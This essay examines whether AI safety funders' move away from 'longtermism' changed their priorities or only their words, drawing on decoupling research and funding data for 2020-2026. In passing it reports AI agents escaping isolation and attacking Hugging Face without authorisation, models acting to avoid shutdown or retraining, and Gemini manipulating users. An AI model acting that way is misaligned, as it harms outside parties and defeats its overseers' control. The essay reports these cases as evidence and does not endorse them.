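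Stephen Clare, in a reply to Barnes, pointed out that organisations could have talked about "caring for future generations". He thought the phrase had warm associations, including with environmentalism and indigenous traditions, and that it kept the distinction between disasters humanity can recover from and those it can't. An organisation that wanted only to escape the word "longtermism" could have used Clare's phrase and kept its old rationale public. Several instead chose "global catastrophic risks", which works equally well for donors who don't share that rationale. That choice makes more sense if they wanted to emphasise near-term danger or reach people who cared about it.

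### What policymakers wanted to hear

A third possible cause is that governments became interested in AI risk in 2023. Officials have to justify their decisions to living voters, so a funder that wants to work with them has good reason to talk about catastrophes in the next few years. Zabel had described a similar problem within effective altruism, writing that it is hard for one community to suit both someone working on US government policy, who needs to look respectable, and someone studying wild animal suffering, who wants to discuss whether insects are conscious.

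Interest in AI safety policy faded faster than the language did. Berger reports less appetite for such policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model, and much-discussed forums in the US Senate led to no meaningful legislation that year. An organised lobby formed against safety rules. In early 2025 France renamed its safety summit the AI Action Summit and gave safety little attention.

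None of this would have made "longtermism" attractive again, because politicians tired of hearing about catastrophe are unlikely to prefer a theory about people a million years from now. But that fatigue may help explain why Open Philanthropy, worried about seeming opposed to AI, took the word "Risks" out of its AI programme's name in October 2025. Shorter timelines can't explain that change, since a closer danger is a reason to keep the word.

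### The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Until 2026, people who justified AI safety by near-term danger had to rely mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests. In March 2025, for example, Berger cited evidence that leading models sometimes act strategically to avoid being switched off or retrained. He also cited warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic that their models were getting close to being able to help design biological weapons. A sceptic could reply that nothing had happened outside a test.

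That reply became much harder to make in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without OpenAI's authorisation. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Wiblin's arguments about how soon AI might become dangerous didn't depend on the break-in, because he had recorded his review of the year's evidence on 3 July, days before it happened.

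The break-in at one company shows that AI agents can already take harmful actions that their developer never approved, against people who had no part in the test. People can object to that without estimating when transformative AI will arrive or holding a view about future generations. The break-in was still far from a catastrophe, and it is little evidence about whether the chance of extinction is 10%, 1% or less.

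The attack on Hugging Face came about three years after most of the renamings, so it can't have caused them. It does fit the prediction in Zabel's memo that recruiting people through effective altruism would look increasingly out of place if timelines became very short, especially if there were "warning shots". The attack also brings people who fear loss of control closer to critics such as Loi and colleagues, since both have reason to object to it.

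## How to tell a change of priorities from a change of words

The renamings of 2023 fit every explanation given so far. An organisation might have dropped "longtermism" to hide its goals, to welcome donors who never shared them, or because the danger seemed closer. Sociologists and management scholars have faced a similar problem since the 1970s when studying schools, companies and charities. They usually compare what an organisation says with a record of what it did.

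### Research on the gap between words and deeds

The basic idea comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argues that organisations adopt the policies, departments and job titles that society considers proper, because these bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. If the official structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation lets its actual practices diverge from that structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In one of their examples, hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates.

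Meyer and Rowan thought labels mattered a lot, since the right ones can turn activities "into valuable services". They also expected decoupling to help an organisation win support from a wider range of outsiders, which is roughly what Giving What We Can wanted from its new category. But they didn't think decoupling had to involve lying. People in such organisations often work hard to make things turn out well and assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test these claims.

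Executive pay provided a good test. In the 1980s, large investors wanted chief executives' pay to depend on several years of results, and many companies announced bonus plans on those terms. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, followed 408 large American companies and checked whether those that told shareholders about a new plan ever reported an award under it. Of 197 new plans, 102 never led to an award. Investors reacted about equally well to the used and unused plans. In the two days around the announcement, shares did 2.1% better than expected at companies with an unused plan and 1.9% better at companies that used theirs. For the unused plans, the gain was 2.8% when the company said the plan would align the chief executive's interests with shareholders' and 1.4% when it didn't.

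Early on, the companies mostly said that the plans would help them keep scarce executives. Later, more of them appealed to shareholders' interests, but Westphal and Zajac report no matching difference in the plans themselves. This is the closest parallel to the switch from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks". It shows that organisations can change the reasons they give without changing what they do, though not that the new reasons were false. Zajac and Westphal (1995) used 15 years of these statements in *Accounting for the Explanations of CEO Compensation* and concluded that they reflected both substance and symbolism.

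Companies that adopted a plan, whether or not they used it, were also less likely to strengthen their boards' control over the chief executive in the following years. If philanthropy works the same way, a new name might relieve some of the pressure to change the grants. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, found a similar gap in share buyback programmes. Companies were more likely to adopt these programmes without carrying them out when executives had power over their boards. A private foundation has no shareholders, so outsiders have even more reason to check its grants.

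A funder that announces a new priority and spends little on it may be insincere, or it may just be short of staff. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in and around San Francisco, 80 of whom discussed a strategic plan in enough detail to classify. At 49 of these charities, planning had become part of everyday work, and at 24 the plan had no effect on it. Some leaders had written a plan mainly because funders wanted to see one. Others had meant to follow theirs, like the head of an infertility support group who made what she thought were decisions and then realised that the group couldn't afford to hire anyone. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, found a similar mixture in 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies, where some gaps between policy and practice were intentional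 and others were unplanned.

An organisation can also do what it says without achieving its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed earlier research and argued that this gap between means and ends has become more common than the gap between policy and practice. They focus on activities whose connection to the goal is hard to see, and think that trying to monitor them leads to perpetual reform and often diverts resources from the goal. AI safety is an extreme case, because nobody can observe an extinction that a grant prevented. We therefore can't tell from a grant's results whether the funder made it for people alive today or for future generations.

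Research on social movements deals more directly with language. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) used fieldwork on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements to explain why people join movements. They described four ways a movement's account of a problem comes to fit the interests and beliefs of potential recruits. Eleven years later, Benford (1997), one of Snow's co-authors, was still calling for systematic empirical studies of framing.

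*What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) found that messages about everyday life appealed to protesters more than abstract or distant ones. If donors are like protesters, they should respond better to "AI might kill you" than to a calculation about trillions of future people. An organisation would then have a good reason to change its language even if its goals had not changed.

Websites are poor evidence of what organizations do, because they can overstate or understate it. Brandtner (2021) compared a survey of nonprofits with five million words from their websites and found frequent inconsistencies. Many nonprofits presented their management as more modern than it was, while ratings led some to play down methods they used.

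Strictly speaking, most of the renamings in AI safety weren't decoupling. The Emerging Challenges Fund, for instance, supported the work its new description promised. Any gap would have been between the reason the fund gave and its managers' actual reason, and grant records can't show that directly.

### Why continued funding proves little

Suppose a foundation funds a laboratory that tests whether AI systems can help people build biological weapons, and renews the grant after it has stopped using the word "longtermism". A funder who cared only about people alive today might well have renewed the grant too, so critics can't treat the renewal as proof that only the language changed. Evidence supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. If nine in ten longtermist funders would renew the grant, and so would nine in ten funders who count only living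 people, we can't tell from the renewal which kind of funder this is, and defenders can't use it as evidence of sincerity either.

Now suppose the foundation pays for a refuge for survivors, which Shulman and Thornley class as a pure longtermist good. I made up the percentages here, but say 30% of longtermist funders would do this and only 3% of other funders. Someone who thought the foundation equally likely to be either kind should now be about 91% confident that it is longtermist, since 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.03) ≈ 0.91. If the foundation doesn't fund a refuge, their confidence should fall only from 50% to 42%, because most longtermists wouldn't have funded one either. Whenever a choice is rare among longtermists and even rarer among everyone else, making it is much more informative than not making it.

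A change of priorities can be told from a change of words only by looking at choices where concern for future generations and concern for people alive today lead to different answers, and there aren't many. One is how much to spend on disasters that humanity could recover from. Another is whether to accept a long pause on AI, which might delay medical advances until after many living people have died. A longtermist could accept that delay if the pause made extinction less likely.

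### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations are worth testing. Pure repackaging means organisations kept the same goals and priorities but changed their language to suit outsiders, whether or not they meant to conceal anything. Convergence means the same work had always made sense for people alive today, so only the language needed to change. Changed timelines means people expected AI sooner but valued the same things as before. Changed values means they came to care less about the far future relative to people alive today.

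| Evidence | Pure repackaging | Convergence | Changed timelines | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | No change due to the new language | No change due to the new language | Faster spending, because there is less time to act | Up or down, depending on how AI safety compares with charities such as bednets |
| Mix of work | Same projects under new headings | Same projects, nearly all defensible for living people alone | More projects that pay off within a few years | More protection for living people, even from dangers that can't cause extinction |
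| Dropped causes | None; projects for the far future get new descriptions | Few, since little depended on the far future | Slow projects, whoever they would help | Projects that mainly help future generations, such as refuges |
| Recoverable catastrophes | Still a low priority, despite the broader name | Little change | More attention only if they also look closer | A priority much nearer to that of extinction |
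| Pausing AI | Willing to accept a long pause at the expense of living people | Support for pauses that also benefit living people | More support for slowing down soon | Less support for very long pauses |
| Private beliefs | Far future ranks higher in private than in public | Longtermists and others favour the same projects | Earlier dates but the same values | The same people rank the far future lower than they used to |

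Total spending is probably the easiest of these to measure and the least useful, since a rise could fit any of the four explanations given the other influences on spending. Pure repackaging and convergence are especially hard to tell apart because both would lead to nearly the same grants. They differ mainly in what they imply about projects that make sense only for the far future and about what people believe in private.

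The explanations can be true together. A funder may expect AI sooner and also choose the words that donors like best. Different people in the same organisation may have supported a new name for different reasons.

### Other reasons for a budget to change

Several things can change what a funder spends without any change in its values:

- A foundation that holds company shares can give more when their price rises. Comparing each cause's share of the budget, rather than its dollars, removes much of this effect.
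- Donors come and go, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022. That moves the field's total spending even if every other donor does the same as before.
- Grants take staff to find and assess. A funder may want to spend more on a subject for years before it hires anyone who knows enough about it.
- New research becomes possible. More capable AI models allow experiments that nobody could have run in 2020, and a funder can't support a project until someone proposes it. A list of rejected applications would help show whether the funder or the applicants had changed.
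- Governments become more or less receptive, which could affect spending on AI governance whatever the funder thinks about future generations.

A hypothetical foundation spends $200 million a year, $20 million of it on AI safety, and renames its longtermist programme. Over the next two years its investments grow by half, and it raises every programme's budget by half, so AI safety gets $30 million. Then another donor goes bankrupt, and the foundation takes $10 million from its reserves to rescue that donor's best AI safety projects. Its AI safety budget has doubled to $40 million since the renaming, although its staff value living and future people exactly as they did before.

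Priorities can also change while spending stays the same. A funder's staff may lose interest in the far future but keep paying for the same work because they have promised grantees five years of support.

### What would count as a real change

A sacrifice would be the best evidence of a change in priorities. For example, a funder might move money from preventing extinction to preparing hospitals for pandemics that humanity would almost certainly survive, which a strict longtermist would usually consider a worse use of the money. The change should also last longer than one budget year and be too large to be explained by market gains, new staff or the other influences.

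Even that wouldn't prove that the funder's values had changed, because it might have decided that such pandemics were more likely, or hospitals cheaper to prepare, than it had thought. Showing a change of values requires either a choice that is hard to explain by new forecasts or opportunities, or private statements from the people who made it that their values have changed. A claim of pure repackaging also needs evidence, ideally several years in which an organisation talked about people alive today but kept siding with future generations when the two groups' interests conflicted. To show concealment, a critic would also need evidence that the organisation's leaders hid their main reason from the people whose money or support they wanted.

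A change in one organisation, even a very large one, isn't a change in the whole field. If one funder provides 60% of a field's money and moves a quarter of its grant money to a new kind of work, 15% of the field's money moves, though no other funder has changed its priorities.

Organisations can also make the same change for different reasons. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest American companies over two decades. They found that early adopters of bonus plans were more likely to use them to align executives' interests with shareholders', while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy. Similarly, one funder might drop "longtermism" because its forecasts changed, and others might follow because the word went out of fashion.

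Surveys of the field have a similar problem. If 70 of the 100 people in a field are longtermists, and another 100 people join, of whom only 30 are, the share of longtermists falls from 70% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. To detect a real change of values, researchers would have to survey the same people twice, or at least compare people who joined at about the same time.

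## Where AI safety money went, 2020 to 2026

Nobody publishes a yearly total for AI safety spending. The best figures come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill estimated that it spent under $30 million a year on AI risk. In 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion in a single year.

The $1 billion figure comes from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote around the start of September 2026. She put the organization's commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

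### What the totals include

Oehlsen's totals cover technical AI safety, security and field-building (courses, fellowships, career advice and other ways of bringing people into the work). Security presumably includes information security, such as protecting AI companies' models from theft. She reports biosecurity separately and doesn't mention AI governance, so the totals may leave out grants for work on laws and treaties.

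Berger has given figures for technical research alone. In his review of 2024, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to it that year. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he put the figure at $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, across more than 200 grants. The $168 million for 2024 is larger because it also includes security and field-building, which together took more than twice as much as research.

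Commitments also differ from annual spending because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Together those grants come to about $138 million but pay for only about $58 million of work a year, so the total for 2026 probably overstates how much extra work will happen that year.

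Open Philanthropy's public database of grants has larger gaps. It generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and Berger warned in March 2025 that it gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 and about 20%, or over $200 million, in 2025.

The best figure for earlier years is a growth rate from Berger's review of 2023. He wrote that grantmaking on global catastrophic risks, which includes biosecurity as well as AI, had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. It hardly increased in 2023, the year Open Philanthropy renamed the portfolio, because the organisation was mainly hiring. So the first big expansion happened while the portfolio was still called Longtermism, and the second began at least a year after the renaming.

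### The budget review that began in 2022

Between these two expansions, Open Philanthropy reconsidered how to divide its money between global catastrophic risks and global health and wellbeing. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that about 70% of its funding through 2022 had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist work. The main limit on the longtermist share had been a shortage of good projects. By 2022 there were enough projects to absorb more money, but Open Philanthropy's available funds had suddenly fallen.

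Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half in 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. In response, it doubled the amount of good it required from each dollar spent on global health and wellbeing, to roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50. By March 2024, its assets had recovered half of the loss.

Berger argued that a smaller budget should reduce spending on health more than on catastrophic risk, because health projects are more alike in value. Suppose a funder has ten health projects that each do between 96 and 104 units of good per dollar, and ten catastrophe projects that range from 10 units to 1,000. If a smaller budget leads the funder to raise its minimum from 95 units to 105, it drops all ten health projects and perhaps one catastrophe project.

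Then FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks, and Berger admits this was very wrong in hindsight. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future philanthropic funding for the area fell by more than half. It usually assumes that the benefit of funding grows with the logarithm of the total, so halving the total doubles the good done by the next dollar.

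This calculation depended largely on money that FTX hadn't given yet, but the collapse had a more immediate effect on the Future Fund's grantees, who had made plans around promises the fund could no longer keep. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for help and found strong projects among them. Early in 2023, it also lifted its pause on new commitments in the area. Some of its later spending therefore replaced money that the field had lost. Berger doesn't say how much, so the growth of Open Philanthropy's budget after 2022 isn't a reliable measure of the whole field's growth.

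The review also considered AI's new prominence, using Open Philanthropy's three usual tests for choosing a cause:

- On importance, Berger's expectations for AI had risen.
- On neglectedness, the risks were getting far more attention, but little money from other philanthropists.
- On tractability, governments had begun holding summits, writing laws and setting up AI safety institutes, so there was more that a grant could achieve.

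Open Philanthropy had already raised its standard for catastrophic risk grants after FTX failed, to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some earlier funding. It kept that standard while planning to double its spending on catastrophic risks. It thought this might be possible because the supply of good projects had been growing by around 50% a year, fast enough to double in less than two years, though Berger saw early signs of a slowdown.

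Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy cut its support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help the world's poorest people. Open Philanthropy had given these charities $350 million in 2022 and planned to return to the 2020 level of $100 million a year, partly because GiveWell had become good at attracting other large donors.

None of the reasons Berger gives is a change in ethics. Share prices, a donor's collapse and more receptive governments all affect what a dollar can achieve, whoever it is meant to help. His higher estimate of AI's importance is a forecast. The higher standard adopted after FTX reflects a dislike of waste, not a view about how much future people matter.

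Ethics could still have affected the outcome, though the published reasons for the review don't include a change of values. Comparing a year of healthy life with a tiny reduction in extinction risk requires deciding how much weight to give people who don't exist yet, and Berger doesn't say what weights the review used. Tuna and Moskovitz also had the final say, since it was their money. Berger mentions that both had become more involved and that Moskovitz had been thinking about moral uncertainty.

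### From too little spending to a billion dollars

The planned doubling was slow to start. Berger came to regret the slow spending on technical safety, which he attributed partly to disappointing results from earlier grants and partly to trouble hiring senior staff, including a failed search for an outside expert to lead the work. Open Philanthropy had recognised the importance of information security early, but nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it.

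Staff shortages could hold back a great deal of money. Between 2019 and 2022, catastrophic risk grants grew more than sevenfold, while the number of staff working on them only doubled. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by someone on Coefficient Giving's grantmaking staff, says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A low grant total in 2023 or 2024 is therefore weak evidence that AI safety was a low priority.

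In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Coefficient Giving wanted to help create new organisations, which takes a lot of staff time for each dollar spent. But within six months it was on course to nearly triple its commitments. It had simplified its approvals so that a typical grant needed active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an AI safety institute.

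Oehlsen gives two reasons for the urgency. Many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner, perhaps within a few years, and she also expects it sooner than she did. She expects a wave of new philanthropic money as well, and wants organisations to grow now so they can use it well.

The first reason fits the view that priorities changed because timelines changed. Zabel now leads a team planning for transformative AI within the next few years. But the second reason would apply to almost any cause, and Coefficient Giving also increased its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. Oehlsen adds that most of the AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

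The people in charge had also changed. Berger and Oehlsen had both run the global health and wellbeing side before they took responsibility for AI. In his 2026 letter, Berger recalls doubting that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He changed his mind after several years of expecting AI progress to slow and seeing it continue. He seems to have revised his forecast rather than followed a hidden longtermist plan, although he and Oehlsen also inherited programmes that longtermists had built.

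### Which shares of the budget moved

Global health spending grew even faster than AI spending between 2024 and 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving described the increase as a one-off surge.

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommended charities |
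|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | $87 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | No comparable figure |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by late summer | $1 billion planned |

In 2024 this AI portfolio received almost twice as much as GiveWell's charities. In 2026 the two should receive similar amounts. Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, according to its newsletter, was $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, co-funded with GiveWell. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million. The funder increased its AI spending without abandoning the most familiar way of saving people alive today.

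Over a longer period, the share for catastrophic risks has probably risen. AI and biosecurity together received $416 million in 2025, about 40% of just over $1 billion in total, compared with roughly 30% for longtermist work through 2022. The 2025 share was higher if the $416 million excludes grants for AI governance. The table's figures for 2026 imply a share of about half at most, because they leave out everything else Coefficient Giving funds, such as farm animal welfare and scientific research.

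Biosecurity's share of the combined money for AI and biosecurity has barely changed. It was about 15% in 2024, 16% in 2025, and 13% in the incomplete figures for 2026. This supports the critics' claim that the mix of causes stayed the same, but only for the period after the renaming, because Open Philanthropy published no matching figures for earlier years.

The split of funding within AI safety changed much more. If Oehlsen's totals include the figures for technical research, research rose from 27% of the AI money in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Funding for security and field-building grew from about $122 million to $194 million, but its share fell.

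A funder that expected transformative AI soon might well make this change, because training new researchers takes time. But Berger also says that better AI models had made useful experiments possible, and that funding and talent had become the main limits on technical progress. A funder could have moved money to research for those reasons alone, even if its timelines had not changed.

### What the grant databases miss

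Outsiders have tried to build a longer record from public databases. *Historical EA funding data* (Rubens, 2025) combined grants from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, added summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators, removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation. Rubens initially concluded that grantmaking connected with effective altruism had fallen steadily since 2022.

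Rubens withdrew part of that conclusion after readers supplied missing figures. One reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Anyone relying on the database could have seen a decline in a year when Coefficient Giving says its AI commitments more than doubled.

The database may still be useful for comparing shares, as long as the missing grants resemble the published ones. When a reader asked about the longtermist category, Rubens did a quick analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants. He found more money for AI than over the previous five years or so and about the same for other catastrophic risks, which suggested that the new AI money hadn't been taken from them. Another reader found this hard to reconcile with the fact that several well-known organisations studying those other risks had shrunk.

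*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) later introduced a website that automatically updates the same kind of data. Soon after its launch, readers noticed that some recent Coefficient Giving grants were missing and that some of the smallest grants looked like errors. Foerster fixed both problems, but the website still includes only grants that funders publish.

### Whether 68% went to evaluations

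*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a LessWrong post from October 2024, claims that 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money that year went to evaluations and benchmarks. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for these tests. The writer downloaded the grants database, selected the AI programme, excluded policy grants and sorted the rest by subject, usually from the grant's name alone. The work took a few hours, and the writer warned that it contained errors.

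The post found $28 million in grants, so 68% is about $19 million, most of it from a single call for benchmark proposals. It also reported that spending on everything else fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The projection is consistent with the 68% figure, since the other 32% is about $9 million over ten months, or $10.8 million for the year at the same rate.

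But the database was incomplete. Berger later put the whole year's technical spending at roughly $50 million, of which about $25 million went to benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. That is about half, or 54% of his later total of $46 million. Spending on other kinds of evaluation may have raised the share somewhat. The post's 68% was a reasonable reading of the database in October 2024 but was probably too high for the full year.

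Spending on other technical work also fell less than the post projected. Subtracting the benchmark grants from Berger's totals leaves between $21 million and $25 million, about twice the post's projection. That is around 60% to 66% below the post's figure for 2022, while the post projected a fall of 83%. The comparison is rough because the post counted some field-building as technical spending.

By 2025, technical spending had grown so much that another $25 million for agent benchmarks would have been only 16% of it. Coefficient Giving has not published the actual share. The post raised the concern that evaluations would show when dangerous AI had arrived without stopping anyone from building it. This is a reasonable concern about tactics, but it doesn't help distinguish longtermists from people who prioritize those alive today, since both would want to know whether a model can help someone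 start a pandemic.

### The other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025). It gave 86% of this, about $29.5 million, to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Coefficient Giving committed about twelve times as much to AI safety, security and field-building that year.

For 2026 the fund added three themed rounds worth $2–4 million each. According to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, their subjects are climate change, animal welfare, and "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". Critics such as Gleiberman could reasonably see a transhumanist aim in the third, though the fund advertised it openly. The first two could together distribute up to $8 million, a fairly large sum for a fund of this size to spend outside AI.

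The Long-Term Future Fund, which Arepo had cited in 2023 as evidence that longtermist labels were surviving, announced its closure in August 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025 alone. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* puts the fund's median grant at $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $6.67 million in 2023 and accepted about 19% of applications.

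In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the lead of the Long-Term Future Fund gave several reasons for closing it. Other funders had moved into the area, the managers had other work that they thought would do more good, and unusual grants created legal and reputational trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund. He didn't mention the reputation of longtermism, but he said the fund's remit had been broadly longtermist on paper and mostly about AI in practice for the last few years.

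The Transformative AI Fund, which took over much of the old fund's role, will support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they involve AI. Its managers also remain open to a few grants on digital sentience and flourishing futures, which matter a great deal to many longtermists. The old fund planned to distribute three-quarters of its remaining money, about $3.7 million in total, to existing applicants and longtermist projects and give the rest to the new fund. The change brought the fund's name closer to what it had already been doing.

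Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing too, so small donors have lost some of their options, at least for now. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't apply its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to a successor with a new team and a different scope. But Longview itself is growing. One of its staff said it directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024.

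Governments have also started funding AI safety. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States and Japan soon set up their own institutes. These budgets don't appear in philanthropic databases. Government and philanthropic work also overlap. According to Berger, a team of engineers organised by the charity Arcadia Impact designed tests for the British institute, and the British and American governments both use benchmarks that Open Philanthropy paid for.

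Newer donors may soon matter more. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but one rough estimate puts its 2026 spending at $250 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to donate about $100 million across its causes. EA Funds cites an estimate that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy.

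If even a small part of that money goes to AI safety, the new funders could change the field's priorities even if every existing funder keeps the same values. Adding these sums together could count some money twice, because funders sometimes give to one another and an adviser such as Longview may report a grant that the donor also reports.

### Governance, communications and politics

No comparable series exists for governance funding. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's governance team issued its first call for proposals and funded work on national policy, company practices and international coordination, but Berger's review gives no total. The LessWrong analysis left out policy grants. Governance may have received tens of millions of dollars a year or much more, and the published figures don't show which.

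Some communications spending is classed as field-building. Open Philanthropy's field-building team pays for media production as well as courses and career advice. In 2022, when its programme for growing effective altruism was still labelled longtermist, it paid for marketing at 80,000 Hours. It also funded Asterisk, the magazine that published Brennan's reply to Torres. A critic could fairly count such grants as spending on persuasion, but the labels don't separate them from training.

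Political donations are even harder to find. American charities can't legally support candidates, so that money has to come from individuals, companies or other kinds of organisation. If a donor gives to both a safety research group and a candidate who favours AI regulation, a grants database would normally list only the first gift. A shift in giving from research to politics could therefore look like a fall in AI safety spending.

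### Misuse, loss of control and harms already occurring

None of these funders publishes totals for misuse, loss of control and present harms, so any estimate has to rely on the grants they describe. The clearest evidence for 2026 concerns loss of control. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. With the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, these sums come to at least $240 million.

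That is nearly a quarter of the $1 billion expected for the year. The true share is probably larger, since many smaller grants must serve the same purpose. But Coefficient Giving chose which grants to describe, and large new organisations make better examples than routine renewals. The $68 million for Epoch doesn't belong in any of the three groups, because better information about AI progress could help with all of them.

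Spending on misuse is harder to separate from spending on loss of control. The $25 million for benchmarks in 2024 helped pay for tests of whether AI can assist with cyberattacks or create pandemics. An AI system that can break into computers for someone who wants to misuse it can also do so without permission, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so the same benchmark could measure both dangers.

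Biosecurity gives a rough upper limit for another part of misuse spending. Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by late summer 2026. That money is meant to protect against accidents and natural outbreaks as well as deliberately engineered pathogens, and much of the danger doesn't depend on AI, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as spending on AI misuse.

The published examples include hardly any spending on harms that AI already causes. The closest is a $500,000 grant described by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. It funds the research group FAR.AI to develop tests of whether AI systems manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked for the same thing directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google reduced the behaviour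 on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant deals with products people use now, but manipulation by more capable systems is also a long-standing worry about loss of control.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving also invited proposals worth $10–30 million in total on how AI can improve health and wellbeing, especially for the global poor. This funding would help people alive today, mostly by spreading the benefits of AI, but it doesn't address the discrimination, working conditions or data centres that concern Loi and colleagues. Even if all $30 million counted as work on present harms, it would equal only about 3% of the AI safety total.

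The complaint that AI safety funders neglect present harms therefore looks largely correct, though hundreds of small grants have no public description beyond a title. These databases also omit foundations outside effective altruism that pay for work on discrimination and surveillance. But the neglect isn't evidence of a hidden concern for the far future, since even a small chance of extinction could lead a funder who cares only about people alive today to make the same choices.

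## What organisations took up and what they dropped

Strategies and calls for proposals are more detailed than grant totals, because organisations use them to tell staff, recruits and applicants what to work on. Grant totals can't show whether a funder chose different work or paid for more of the same. What an organisation drops is usually better evidence of its priorities than what it adds, because dropping a subject nearly always disappoints somebody, while adding one is easy when money is plentiful.

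### Three organisations then and now

80,000 Hours, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) all worked on AI risk in 2020 and had changed course by 2026.

| Organisation | | 2020–2022 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Purpose | Help people into careers that tackle the world's most pressing problems | Help people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI |
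| | Main work | Articles, podcast, job board, advice, headhunting | The same plus video, with almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AI |
| | Main threat | AI, followed by pandemics, nuclear war and others | AGI, including its use to seize power |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Purpose | Improve the long-term future | Closed; its successor deals with transformative AI |
| | Main work | Small grants to individuals and young projects | The successor takes over much of this role |
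| | Main threat | Several catastrophic risks, in practice mostly AI | AI, with pandemics and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved |
| MIRI | Purpose | Make sure that superintelligent AI turns out well | Stop anyone from building it |
| | Main work | Technical research | Public argument and policy |
| | Main threat | Loss of control | Loss of control |

MIRI changed its work the most. In 2020 its staff mainly did mathematical research on how to make very capable AI safe. They now put much of their effort into persuading the public and governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They fear the same thing as before but have much less hope that research will solve the problem in time.

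These three organisations don't represent the whole field, and policy research groups such as GovAI may have changed differently. But none of the three replaced a danger to future generations with a danger to living people. AI, which can endanger either group, was already the main threat they focused on.

### 80,000 Hours and AGI

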